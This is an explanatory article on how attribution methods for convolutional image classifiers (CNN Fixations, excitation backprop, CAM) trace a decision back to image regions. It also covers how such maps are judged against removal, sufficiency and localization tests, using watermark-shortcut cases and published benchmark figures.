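# Which image regions drive a CNN's decision, and do region-finding methods agree with perturbation tests?

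## What does it mean for an image region to drive a CNN's decision?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model that is usually used to assign an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse" or "goldfish". Training adjusts its millions of internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels on a set of example images. Nobody writes down a rule for recognising a horse, so people who use a CNN often have to find out afterwards which part of a photograph produced the label. Some techniques work backwards through the network's computation, as CNN Fixations does when it traces the winning class to individual pixels. Others alter the image and record how the output changes; occlusion, for example, covers one patch at a time. Different techniques often give different results, partly because of error and partly because "this region drove the decision"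 has at least four meanings.

### From pixels to a class score

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. Many experiments on this subject use VGG-16, a network that Oxford researchers released in 2014. It takes images of 224 by 224 pixels.

The first convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant. Most networks then replace negative results with zero. A 3-by-3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 down its right column gives a large result wherever dark pixels sit to the left of bright ones, so it detects one kind of vertical edge. The grid of results for one filter is its feature map, and each number in the grid is the activation of one neuron. A layer has dozens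 or hundreds of filters. The next layer's filters slide over all of those feature maps together, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Filters many layers later can respond to eyes or wheels.

A neuron in the first layer depends on only 3 by 3 pixels, and that patch is its receptive field. A neuron in the second layer depends on 3 by 3 first-layer neurons, so its receptive field is 5 by 5 pixels, and in the third layer it is 7 by 7. Pooling layers widen the receptive field faster. Max pooling, the usual kind, splits each feature map into 2 by 2 blocks and passes on only the largest activation in each, so the other three have no effect on later layers. This halves the map's height and width.

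VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers with pooling layers among them, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from all the neurons in the previous layer. The last layer has one neuron per class, whose output is the class score. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) interprets this score as the amount of evidence for or against the class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so each probability depends on the scores of all the classes. Covering part of a picture can therefore raise the probability of "horse" merely by lowering the score of "cow", even if the score of "horse" stays the same.

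### Attribution maps and baselines

Fully connected layers mix information from all positions, so the class score doesn't show which parts of the image produced it. An attribution map is an attempt to recover that information. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the task as finding how much each of the N numbers in an input contributes to the score of one target class. These contributions, arranged in the shape of the image, form the map. Software usually displays it as a heatmap, with red for pixels that raise the score and blue for pixels that lower it. Each map is specific to one image and one class, so the "horse" map and the "car" map of the same photograph can look quite different.

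Saying that a pixel mattered implies a comparison with an image that lacks it. A CNN's input must have a number in every position, so the pixel has to be replaced with other content, called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, list the common baselines: all zeros, the average of the data, samples from the training set, or a blurred copy of the image. They argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a heatmap can be interpreted only together with the baseline and the other choices behind it. An all-zero baseline is black in the ordinary colour encoding, so replacing the pixels of a pure black horse with it leaves the image unchanged.

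### Four questions about one photograph

A CNN labels a photograph of a horse in a meadow "horse". The photograph has a photographer's watermark in one corner, and someone suspects that the watermark drove the decision.

A region's contribution is the share of the class score that came from it, such as how much of the horse score came from the watermark. Every neuron computes a sum whose terms are activations times weights, so one can start at the class score and divide it among its terms, layer by layer, down to the pixels. According to Samek and colleagues, a feature receives a large share only if it is present, meaning it differs from a reference value, and the output is sensitive to it. The division is arithmetic at a single neuron but less clear-cut over many layers, where one has to choose a rule for handling negative terms, and different rules give different maps.

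Sensitivity is how much the class score would change if the watermark became slightly brighter or fainter. The gradient measures this as the rate at which the score changes per unit of change in each pixel. It describes only the effect of very small changes to this image.

The removal effect measures how far the class score would fall if the watermark were not there. It is the class score of the original image minus the class score of the image with the watermark replaced by the baseline.

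The remaining possibility is that the region is sufficient for the decision. The watermark's pixels are a sufficient set if the network still predicts "horse" when we replace every other pixel with the baseline. Causal definitions of relevance also use the idea of sufficiency.

The four can disagree even in a simple example. Suppose the horse score is the larger of two numbers, 8 from the head and 7 from the legs, that a removed part counts as zero, and that the best rival class, "cow", scores 5. The whole score of 8 came from the head, and neither slightly changing the legs nor removing them affects it. Yet the legs alone would give a score of 7 and the label "horse", so removing the head lowers the score by only one point and leaves the label unchanged. Now suppose the score is the smaller of the two numbers. Removing either part brings it to zero, so neither part is enough alone. Max pooling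 computes the "larger of" function thousands of times per image, so the first situation is not unusual in a CNN.

### An example with two investments

Ancona and colleagues separate sensitivity from removal with a model that involves no images. It predicts a person's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar in the second brings almost ten times as much, whatever the amounts already invested. If x1 is $100,000 and x2 is $1,000, C is $115,000. Setting x1 to zero lowers C by $105,000, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by $10,000. (The paper mistakenly prints the last figure as 1,000, but its own total requires 10,000.) The second investment therefore ranks higher by gradient, but the first ranks higher by removal effect. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient shows where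 the next dollar would earn the most, while the removal effect measures how much each existing investment contributes to the total.

In the savings example, an investment's contribution equals the effect of removing it, because its term disappears from the sum. This holds only for the zero baseline. Compared with a saver who would have put $100,000 into the first investment anyway and nothing into the second, the first investment makes no difference and the second makes a difference of $10,000. Sufficiency is defined relative to a decision, which here can be whether the savings reach a goal. If the goal is $100,000, only the first investment is sufficient by itself. If the goal is $110,000, both investments are needed.

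Ancona and colleagues call gradient-based answers "local" and removal-based answers "global". These terms can be confusing because Samek and colleagues, like much of the field, use "local" for any explanation of a single prediction and "global" for a description of the whole model.

Because a CNN is not a weighted sum of its pixels, a region's contribution may not equal the effect of removing it. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they compare, the attributions of every possible group of features add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model behaves linearly. One number per pixel cannot record that either the head or the legs would be enough for the decision.

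Sensitivity also differs from the other senses of "drive" in trained networks, sometimes in odd ways. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a CNN that plays the video game Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air. A map of contributions was concentrated on the ball. The gradient map was strongest around the ball, at the places where the ball would have to be to change the network's output most steeply. Samek and colleagues report a case from image classification in which they removed pixels in the order given by a sensitivity map. With a tenth of the pixels gone, a photograph of a Swiss mountain dog had lost most of its class score but still looked almost intact. Those pixels had a large removal effect, but a person would not identify them as the dog.

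### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A good map is usually called "faithful". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about text rather than images, stresses that an explanation can persuade its readers and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

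With images, it is easy to confuse the regions a person finds relevant with the regions the network used. A heatmap that covers the horse looks right, and one scattered over the grass looks like a failure of the method, even though the network may have used the grass. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour maps that match their expectations over maps that better reflect the network. Samek and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for heatmaps, because an expert could provide it only by already understanding how the network decides.

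Researchers therefore measure faithfulness indirectly, and the four meanings reappear in their measurements. One common criterion, comprehensiveness, is how far the score drops when the features selected by the explanation are removed. Another, sufficiency, is how well those features alone preserve the score. In the head-and-legs example, an explanation that selects only the legs does as badly as possible on comprehensiveness and quite well on sufficiency. Calling a map "faithful" is therefore ambiguous unless the test is named.

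### What the distinction means for a watermark

Watermarks are a popular test case because everyone agrees they are not part of the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that about a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection, had a source tag near the bottom edge. One classifier's heatmap for "horse" was concentrated on this tag. When they edited the tag out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the image as "horse". The first edit is a removal test, and the second is close to a sufficiency test. The second test is a hard one because the tag had to outweigh the visual evidence for a car, which a blank background would not have contained.

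That classifier was a Fisher vector model, not a CNN. This older design feeds hand-made image descriptors to a linear classifier. The CNN that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared with this model gave almost the same output with and without the tag.

CNNs do pick up watermarks elsewhere. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many training pictures of the class "carton" in ImageNet, the collection used to train most image classifiers, have Chinese characters across the middle. They laid a transparent watermark over every image in the validation set. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The overall fall might partly reflect damage to the picture, since the watermark covers the centre, but such damage cannot explain the rise on cartons or the increase in the average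 probability of "carton" across all images, from 0.07% to more than 7%. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested 20 ImageNet networks, most of them CNNs, with random strings of characters and found that the classes "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also respond to Chinese watermarks.

The carton case also shows how asking only one question can be falsely reassuring. None of the carton pictures in the original validation set has a watermark, and ResNet-50 still gets 48% of them right. A perfectly faithful map would mark the box in those images, so an auditor who checked only them would find nothing wrong. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, caution that single maps may fail to reveal a shortcut like the watermark even when the network consistently exploits it. They propose averaging over many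 images by named part. In their experiment with watermarked zebra pictures, the watermark scored 0.0135 per pixel and the mane 0.0051.

The opposite mistake is to take a highlighted watermark as proof that the CNN relies on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained CNNs to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs: one with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with the watermark on half of each, and one with no watermarks. The watermark helps to tell cats from dogs only in the first version, but five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three cases. Whether the watermark had been a clue or noise in training explained at most 3% of the variation in that importance. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, also marked the watermark. When Clark and colleagues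 reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, two of the methods gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it, although the picture was the same.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow conspicuous structure in the image. This is a serious result for anyone using such maps to find shortcuts, but it does not show that every map misrepresented the network's computation. Networks trained without watermarks also did worse on watermarked images. Their AUROC, the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the test set where most dogs had a watermark. The watermark therefore changed their scores, and a map of contributions or removal effects should mark it, even though these networks had not learned to associate it with the class "dog". Clark and colleagues also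 took absolute values, which removes the difference between a watermark that raises the "dog" score and one that lowers it. Scoring the same photographs with and without the watermark, separately for cats and dogs, would show that difference.

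## How do CNN Fixations and excitation backprop trace a decision back to pixels?

A class score is a sum of activations times weights, and each activation comes from another sum in the layer below. CNN Fixations and excitation backprop follow these sums backwards from the winning class towards the image, keeping the terms that raised the score. Both methods identify regions that contributed to the score, but neither tests the effect of removing them. Excitation backprop, the older method (2016), records how large each term was. CNN Fixations mostly records only which neurons helped, so it is easier to work through by hand.

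### The CNN Fixations algorithm

Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *CNN Fixations*, start from the predicted class's neuron in the last layer. They use the important neurons in each layer to identify those in the layer below, continuing until they reach the input pixels. They call the resulting pixels CNN fixations, by loose analogy with the points where human eyes rest. The procedure needs the network's weights and the activations from one forward pass, but no gradients or retraining.

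In a fully connected layer, the algorithm multiplies each input activation by its weight and keeps every input whose product is positive. Suppose a neuron on the current list takes input from neurons A, B and C, with activations of 3, 1 and 2 and weights of 2, −1 and 0.5. The products are 6, −1 and 1, so A and C go on the next list. The algorithm treats them equally, although A contributed six times as much as C. It repeats this for every neuron on the current list and combines the results into the next one.

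A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from a small window in every feature map, or channel, of the layer below. Here the algorithm sums the products in each channel and keeps only the channel with the largest sum. For example, a filter with a 2-by-2 window and two channels might have products of 4, −1, 2 and 0 in channel A, which sum to 5. If the products in channel B sum to 3, the algorithm drops B, even though B supplied 3/8 of the total.

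Within the winning channel, the algorithm keeps one location. Algorithm 2 in the final version of the paper picks the location with the largest product, which in channel A is the one with the 4. However, Mopuri and colleagues write that in all their experiments they kept the same position as the neuron above, which takes less computation. They found no significant difference between the two options. This shortcut ignores the individual products, so in the toy example it could pick the location with the −1. With a 3-by-3 filter, the two options differ by at most one step per layer, but one step in the last convolutional layers of VGG-16 corresponds to 16 pixels in the image.

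At a max pooling layer, the algorithm goes to the location of the largest activation, which is the only one the layer passes on.

Newer networks need a few more rules. An inception block, the building block of GoogLeNet, runs several convolutions side by side and stacks their feature maps, so the channel number identifies the branch that produced an activation. DenseNet also stacks copies of earlier feature maps, and the algorithm carries a location back to the layer that the copy came from. A residual network (ResNet) adds the output of a few convolutional layers to an unchanged copy of their input, and the algorithm follows whichever term is larger at that location. The rules for inception and DenseNet are exact, but the rule for ResNet can discard almost half of a sum. If the copy contributes 5.1 and the convolutions contribute 4.9, the algorithm follows the copy and drops the convolutions'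 contribution.

Finally, the algorithm merges the red, green and blue channels, so that each fixation is a position in the image. To make a heatmap, Mopuri and colleagues delete isolated fixations and blur the rest, so the map is brightest where fixations are dense.

### What the trace leaves out

A fixation has no strength, so the difference between contributions of 6 and 1 disappears at the first step. Mopuri and colleagues argue in an early version of the paper that the density of fixations makes up for this, because repeated evidence marks a region as more important. But the final pseudocode deletes duplicates after each convolutional layer, so density reflects how many different neurons the trace passed through, not how much they contributed.

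Fixations also leave out negative evidence, so if the grass in the meadow lowered the horse score, no fixation would show it. A neuron that responds to four legs and supports "horse" and "cow" equally would still be on the list for "horse", so fixations can show why the horse score was high but not why it was higher than the cow score.

CNN Fixations probably loses the most by ignoring runner-up channels. Each neuron it traces in a convolutional layer leads to only one neuron in the layer below, so the trace can branch in the fully connected layers but not after them. *Per-Pixel Feedback for improving Semantic Segmentation* (Ganeshan, 2017), a thesis partly supervised by Babu, extends fixations to a network that assigns a class to every pixel, and it gives some idea of how much a single path misses. Ganeshan took more than 200,000 traced points from five images and found that it took as many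 as 15 inputs per layer to account for half of each neuron's activation. Following them all is infeasible, because ten layers at that rate would turn one starting point into more than 500 billion. The figure does not carry over exactly, since Ganeshan counted individual neurons and CNN Fixations adds up whole channels before choosing one, but it suggests that the strongest single path usually carries less than half of the evidence.

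In the head-and-legs example, when the horse score is the larger of the two numbers, all the fixations land on the head, but removing the head would not make the score collapse.

### Excitation backprop keeps the proportions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, replace the yes-or-no lists with probabilities. Imagine a walker who starts at the neuron for "horse" and steps down one layer at a time. At each neuron the walker picks one of its inputs at random, with a preference for inputs that contributed more. The probability of stepping from neuron i to input j is

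P(j | i) = a(j)·w(j,i) / Σ a(k)·w(k,i)

where a(j) is the activation of input j and w(j,i) is the weight between j and i. The sum runs over all inputs k with positive weights, and inputs with negative weights get a probability of zero. The formula requires activations that are never negative, which is true of networks that replace negative results with zero.

With the activations and weights from the earlier example, the positive products are 6 and 1, so the walker goes to neuron 1 with probability 6/7 and to neuron 3 with probability 1/7. CNN Fixations would have listed both neurons without distinguishing between them. In the convolutional example, channel B is no longer discarded. If all its products are positive, the positive products in both channels add up to 9, and B gets a third of the probability. Excitation backprop still ignores negative evidence, such as the −1 in channel A.

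One neuron can feed several neurons in the layer above. Its total probability is therefore a sum over all of them:

P(j) = Σ P(j | i)·P(i)

An input that supplies half of neuron 1 and all of neuron 3 gets 1/2 · 6/7 + 1/7, or 4/7. Zhang and colleagues call this total the marginal winning probability (MWP). The formula computes the probabilities for a whole layer at once from those of the layer above, so there is no need to simulate any walks.

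Excitation backprop does not go all the way back to the pixels. Its formula does not allow negative values, and many networks make some pixel values negative by subtracting the average colour from an image before processing it. Zhang and colleagues stop at an intermediate layer, add up the probabilities of all channels at each position and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image. They chose the stopping layer separately for each network, using held-out images.

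### The contrastive version

The MWP map does not separate classes well. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" also marked the zebra. Zhang and colleagues solved this by adding an opposite neuron for each class. The "non-elephant" neuron has the same weights as the "elephant" neuron, with the signs reversed. They subtract the probabilities for "non-elephant" from those for "elephant", pass the differences down through the network, and set any negative final values to zero. They call the result the contrastive MWP, or c-MWP.

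In the three-neuron example, reversing the signs gives weights of −2, 1 and −0.5. Only neuron 2 has a positive weight, so it gets all the probability. Subtracting these probabilities from the original ones leaves 6/7 for neuron 1, −1 for neuron 2 and 1/7 for neuron 3. An input further down that supplies half of neuron 1 and all of neuron 2 gets 3/7 − 1 = −4/7. It disappears from the map because it supported the opposite class more than the class itself. An input that supplies the other half of neuron 1 and nothing else keeps its 3/7.

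Negative evidence thus returns, but only at the last layer. Below it, the walker still ignores negative weights.

On a difficult set of photographs described below, c-MWP with GoogLeNet found the right object 72.3% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues computed the two maps separately, rescaled them and subtracted them only at the end, accuracy fell to 58.1%, slightly below the 60.4% of plain MWP. When they left out the division that turns products into probabilities, it fell to 41.6%. The same subtraction method raised the accuracy of deconvolution, an older method of passing signals backwards, from 49.4% to 67.7%. It didn't improve class activation maps (CAM), which are weighted sums of a network's last feature maps, because reversing the weights of such a sum only flips the sign of the map.

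### The pointing game

These percentages come from the pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues devised to compare maps. The experimenter names a class present in the image and finds the highest point of the map for that class. If the point lies on an object of the class, or within 15 pixels of one, it counts as a hit. The score is the share of hits, averaged over classes. A map can score a hit without covering the whole object, even if the network would not have predicted the class.

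Zhang and colleagues used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and 40,137 from COCO, a collection of more crowded scenes with 80 classes. They also scored a difficult subset, in which the target fills less than a quarter of the image and an object of another class is present. The results for GoogLeNet, in percent, were:

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
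| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| MWP | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| c-MWP | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The row for the centre of the image shows that always pointing at the middle scores 69.5% on the full VOC set, so a high score there isn't enough to show that a method can locate objects. The lead of c-MWP is convincing mainly on the difficult subsets, where it beats every other method by more than ten percentage points. Plain MWP does about as well as the gradient, so the probabilities alone add little on this test, and most of the gain comes from the contrast. The pattern is similar with VGG-16, where c-MWP scored 66.8% on the difficult VOC photographs, the gradient 56.8% and MWP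 55.1%.

A miss in the pointing game need not mean that the map is wrong. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which the map for "sink" peaks on the faucet and the map for "skis" peaks on the ski poles. They count these as failures and explain that the objects often occur together. But if the network learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, a faithful map should mark the faucet. In another of their examples, the map for "father" concentrates on the child, but there they treat the result as a discovery about what the classifier had learned. The game measures whether a map finds the object that people named, so a faithful map can fail if the network relies on shortcuts.

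### Drawing boxes around objects

A related test, weakly supervised object localization, measures how well an attribution map locates the whole object when the network has learned only from class labels. The experimenter turns the map into a rectangle and compares it with one that a person drew. The two usually count as a match if the area of their overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, is at least 0.5. Two equal rectangles that share half of their area fail this test, because they score only a third.

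Mopuri and colleagues ran this test on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The network also had to predict the right class, so a misclassified image counts as an error however good the rectangle is. They compared fixations with gradient maps, c-MWP, CAM and Grad-CAM, a variant of CAM that works on more kinds of network. The error rates in percent, where lower is better, were:

| Network | CNN Fixations | Grad-CAM | CAM | c-MWP | Gradient |
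|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 65.70 | 71.16 | 67.19* | 72.31 | 65.17 |
| VGG-16 | 55.22 | 56.51 | 57.20* | 64.18 | 61.12 |
| GoogLeNet | 57.53 | 74.26 | 60.09 | 69.25 | 61.31 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.31 | 64.84 | 48.34 | 65.94 | 57.97 |
| DenseNet-121 | 56.72 | 75.29 | 55.37 | 64.97 | 67.49 |

CNN Fixations has the lowest error on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet and the second lowest on the other three networks. Mopuri and colleagues conclude that their method works consistently across architectures, whereas others do well only on some. This is fair to Grad-CAM, whose error ranges from 56.51% to 75.29%. It is less fair to CAM, whose error is about six percentage points lower than that of CNN Fixations on ResNet-101 and slightly lower on average over the five networks (57.6% against 57.9%). CAM needs a particular kind of final layer, so Mopuri and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain the networks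 marked with asterisks. The rebuilt AlexNet and VGG-16 lost 8.5% and 2.2% in recognition performance, which alone could explain part of CAM's higher error on those two.

Using c-MWP as the competitor also put excitation backprop at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues had run a similar ImageNet test with GoogLeNet, with the correct class given. The error rate was 57.0% for c-MWP but 38.7% for plain MWP, which did better than the gradient (41.6%) and CAM (48.1%). c-MWP wins the pointing game by a wide margin but does badly at drawing bounding boxes, because the contrast removes everything except the most distinctive part of an object, which is often small. Results on Flickr30k Entities, a test of matching phrases to image regions, fit this explanation. On the whole set, the top-ranked region was right for 28.5% of phrases with MWP and 26.2% with c-MWP, but for small regions c-MWP did better,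 with 21.2% against 15.0% for MWP.

Neither ranking can reflect faithfulness, because both maps describe the same network and the same images. The tests differ in whether a method gets credit for one good point or for covering the object.

Mopuri and colleagues ran a finer comparison on Graz-2, a set of photographs of bikes, cars and people with 150 test images per class. They retrained VGG-16 for the three classes and measured what share of the pixels marked by a map lie on the object, at the threshold where false positives and false negatives balance. Fixations reached 71.21% for bikes, 62.15% for cars and 61.27% for people, an average of 64.88%. The best competitor was WS-SC, a method made for this kind of task, with 60.52%. Grad-CAM averaged 60.09%, c-MWP 50.89% and the gradient 36.88%. Mopuri and colleagues attribute the fixations' higher score to resolution, because Grad-CAM enlarges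 a coarse grid while fixations are individual pixels. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns how sharply a map outlines a bike, and a network can recognise a bike without using its outline.

### Problems with localization as a test

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, show that class labels alone do not always determine where the object is. In their example, ducks are usually photographed on water and their feet are often hidden, so a patch of water may be better evidence for "duck" than a patch showing a duck's foot. If the probability of "duck" is 0.6 given water and 0.4 given feet, a threshold of 0.5 selects only the water and a threshold of 0.3 selects both, but no threshold selects only the feet. Choe and colleagues prove that no threshold can separate the object from the background whenever some part of the background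 is more strongly associated with the class than some part of the object, even for a method that knows all the probabilities exactly.

If a network relies on water to make its decision, a map that marks the water is correct, but the test counts it as an error. This makes the test flawed as a way to check what drove the decision. For someone who wants accurate bounding boxes, the problem is instead in the training data.

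Each method also needs a threshold for how bright a pixel must be to fall inside the rectangle, and Choe and colleagues found that the best value depends heavily on the data and the network. They gave CAM and five newer methods the same number of hand-drawn rectangles for tuning and scored each method at its best threshold. The newer methods showed no major improvement over CAM, although reported accuracy on ImageNet had risen from 43.6% for CAM to 48.7% for later methods. Training a localizer directly on those few rectangles worked better than any of the six methods. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy dropped significantly when they chose models and thresholds without hand-drawn rectangles.

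Choe and colleagues did not test fixations or excitation backprop, but their criticism applies to the ImageNet comparison. Mopuri and colleagues tuned their own method and the thresholds for c-MWP and some of the gradient maps, but took the thresholds for CAM and Grad-CAM from the original papers. With 50,000 images, their method's lead of 1.29 percentage points over Grad-CAM on VGG-16 is too large to be sampling error, but a better threshold for Grad-CAM might well erase it.

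The rectangles depend on two tuned settings, although Mopuri and colleagues claim that backtracking involves "no hyper-parameters or heuristics". Both settings control the deletion of isolated fixations. They delete a fixation if fewer than 5% of all fixations lie within a circle around it, and the circle's radius is 9% to 11% of the image diagonal, depending on the network. They chose these values on held-out images. Their claim is defensible for the tracing itself, if one doesn't count the decision to keep a single channel as a heuristic.

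This clean-up is reasonable for localization but risky for explanation, because it assumes that the evidence forms one or a few large clusters. If 4% of the fixations fell on a watermark in the corner of the horse photograph and the rest lay far from it, the procedure would delete every fixation on the watermark.

### Does the trace depend on the class?

Mopuri and colleagues conclude that a single pass through the network suffices for a "faithful visual explanation" of the label. They don't test this directly, since they never remove the fixated pixels to see whether the score falls. They compare fixations with rectangles and outlines that people drew, and show examples of captions and sketches. More basically, the trace should change when the class or the learned weights change, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

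Some of their examples look encouraging because the fixations in photographs that VGG-16 misclassified lie on the object the network named, such as a loafer in a picture labelled "suit". Mopuri and colleagues do not show the fixations for "suit" in the same picture, though, so a reader cannot tell how much the two maps would differ.

Their test with adversarial images is harder to interpret. They used DeepFool, a program that adds barely visible noise to an image until the network changes its answer. The network relabeled a porcupine as a "marmoset" and a spoonbill as a "crane". The Grad-CAM maps changed, but the fixations stayed on the animal. Mopuri and colleagues present this as robustness, which it is if the goal is to find the animal. But something in the pixels changed the network's answer, and fixations that stay the same may have missed it. They may also still mark the right region,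 because the noise that changed the answer may be on the animal itself. Copying the original pixels back into the fixated region and checking whether "porcupine" returns would help to decide, though two images are too few to settle the question.

In an experiment that appears in the 2017 version of the paper but not the final one, Mopuri and colleagues applied the method to a VGG-16 with random weights. The network had learned nothing about any class, but the fixations still picked out what they call meaningful locations. They saw this as an advantage over methods that use gradients. As a test of explanation, the result counts more clearly against fixations, because if a map looks sensible without any learning, much of its appearance must come from the image and the architecture. The simple edge detector that Clark and colleagues tried on watermarks also produced sensible-looking maps without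 any learning.

The rule for fully connected layers, of which VGG-16 has three, may be part of the cause. Suppose the list has 100 neurons after the first step back from the class. An active neuron in the next layer down joins the new list if it has a positive weight to any of those 100. If the weights' signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of a neuron being left out would be 1 in 2^100, so the list would include practically every active neuron, whatever the class. Neurons that support many others appear on the list more often, but the algorithm deletes duplicates soon afterwards. This is only a rough argument, because the signs of trained weights are not random, and it does not apply to networks with a single fully connected layer, such as GoogLeNet and ResNet.

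Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove a corresponding result for excitation backprop in *When Explanations Lie*, which studies methods that replace the gradient with their own rules for passing relevance backwards. Excitation backprop passes down only positive shares, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. The method then produces nearly the same pattern at the input, apart from its overall scale, regardless of the relevance it starts with at the output.

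For example, suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its probability to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. A trace from class 1 has probabilities (1, 0) at the top, then (0.6, 0.4), (0.52, 0.48) and (0.504, 0.496). A trace from class 2 gives the same pairs in reverse. After three layers, the two maps differ by less than one percentage point at each position. Negative entries could keep the maps distinct, but the rule excludes them.

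Sixt and colleagues found the same behaviour in practice, with 200 ImageNet images on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, beginning with the last layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from excitation backprop and most related methods hardly depended on the later layers, although those layers determine the predicted class. They also computed maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", using a rule equivalent to excitation backprop's on VGG-16, and the two maps were almost identical. The elephant map that also marked the zebra was presumably an early example of this.

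The theorem is compatible with c-MWP's good results in the pointing game, which uses only the highest point of each map. In the two-neuron example, the contrastive version can start from the difference between the classes, (1, −1), and after three layers it has (0.008, −0.008). These values are tiny, but the part that both classes share has cancelled out, and the highest point is still in the right place. Zhang and colleagues also stop at an intermediate layer, so their maps go through fewer multiplications than a trace to the pixels would, and convergence is slower in convolutional layers because each neuron connects only to its neighbourhood. It seems reasonable to trust a c-MWP map to separate two objects in a scene, and to be much more careful with a plain MWP map as an account of why one class won.

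### Fixations in segmentation networks

Mopuri and colleagues published the final version of CNN Fixations in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in May 2019. In the 2017 thesis, Ganeshan had already tried the idea on segmentation networks, which assign a class to each pixel. These networks have no single class neuron to start from, so Ganeshan started from every output position with the chosen label, such as "cat". The thesis also describes an earlier form of CNN Fixations that kept the K strongest inputs at each layer. The published algorithm instead keeps all positive inputs in fully connected layers and one channel in convolutional layers.

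In the segmentation version, the rule for choosing each location affected where the fixations landed. Ganeshan compared three rules on 1,449 images from PASCAL VOC 2012: always keep the position of the neuron above, always move to the strongest input, or move only in ordinary convolutions and not in "atrous" ones, whose filters have gaps and therefore cover a wider area. Always moving put more fixations outside the object than the other two rules did. Ganeshan thought the strongest activations came from beyond the object, which would make those outside fixations more faithful. Ganeshan's thesis still recommends the third rule, partly because its fixations followed the inner edges of objects instead of "random edges outside the object", a reason based on how plausible the map looks.

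Ganeshan also covered distinctive parts of animals, such as the face, and ran the segmentation network again. In most of the examples, the network still labelled the rest of the body correctly. But covering the face lowered the activation for "cat" across the visible body, so the face had been strengthening the evidence in places far from it. Ganeshan used this finding to design extra training objectives that spread evidence from distinctive parts to the rest of an object. They improved one network on PASCAL VOC 2012, but the thesis does not establish whether they would help other networks.

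## How do class activation maps find discriminative regions?

Class activation mapping (CAM) goes back only one step through a network, from the class score to the last convolutional layer. In many networks this step is a weighted sum, so CAM can divide the score exactly among the positions in that layer. CNN Fixations and excitation backprop go back layer by layer, using a rule at each layer to select which terms to keep. CAM avoids most of these choices, but its map is coarse, often 7 by 7 cells for a whole photograph, and it is not obvious which pixels each cell represents.

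### Dividing the score among cells

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed CAM for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling replaces each feature map with the average of its activations. One fully connected layer then turns these averages into class scores. Let A(k,p) be the activation of feature map k at cell p, Z the number of cells, and w(k) the weight that connects map k to the class. Apart from a constant, the class score is

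S = Σk w(k) · (1/Z) · Σp A(k,p)

The order of addition makes no difference, so one can add up the feature maps at each cell first:

S = (1/Z) · Σp M(p), where M(p) = Σk w(k)·A(k,p)

M is the class activation map, and its average is the class score.

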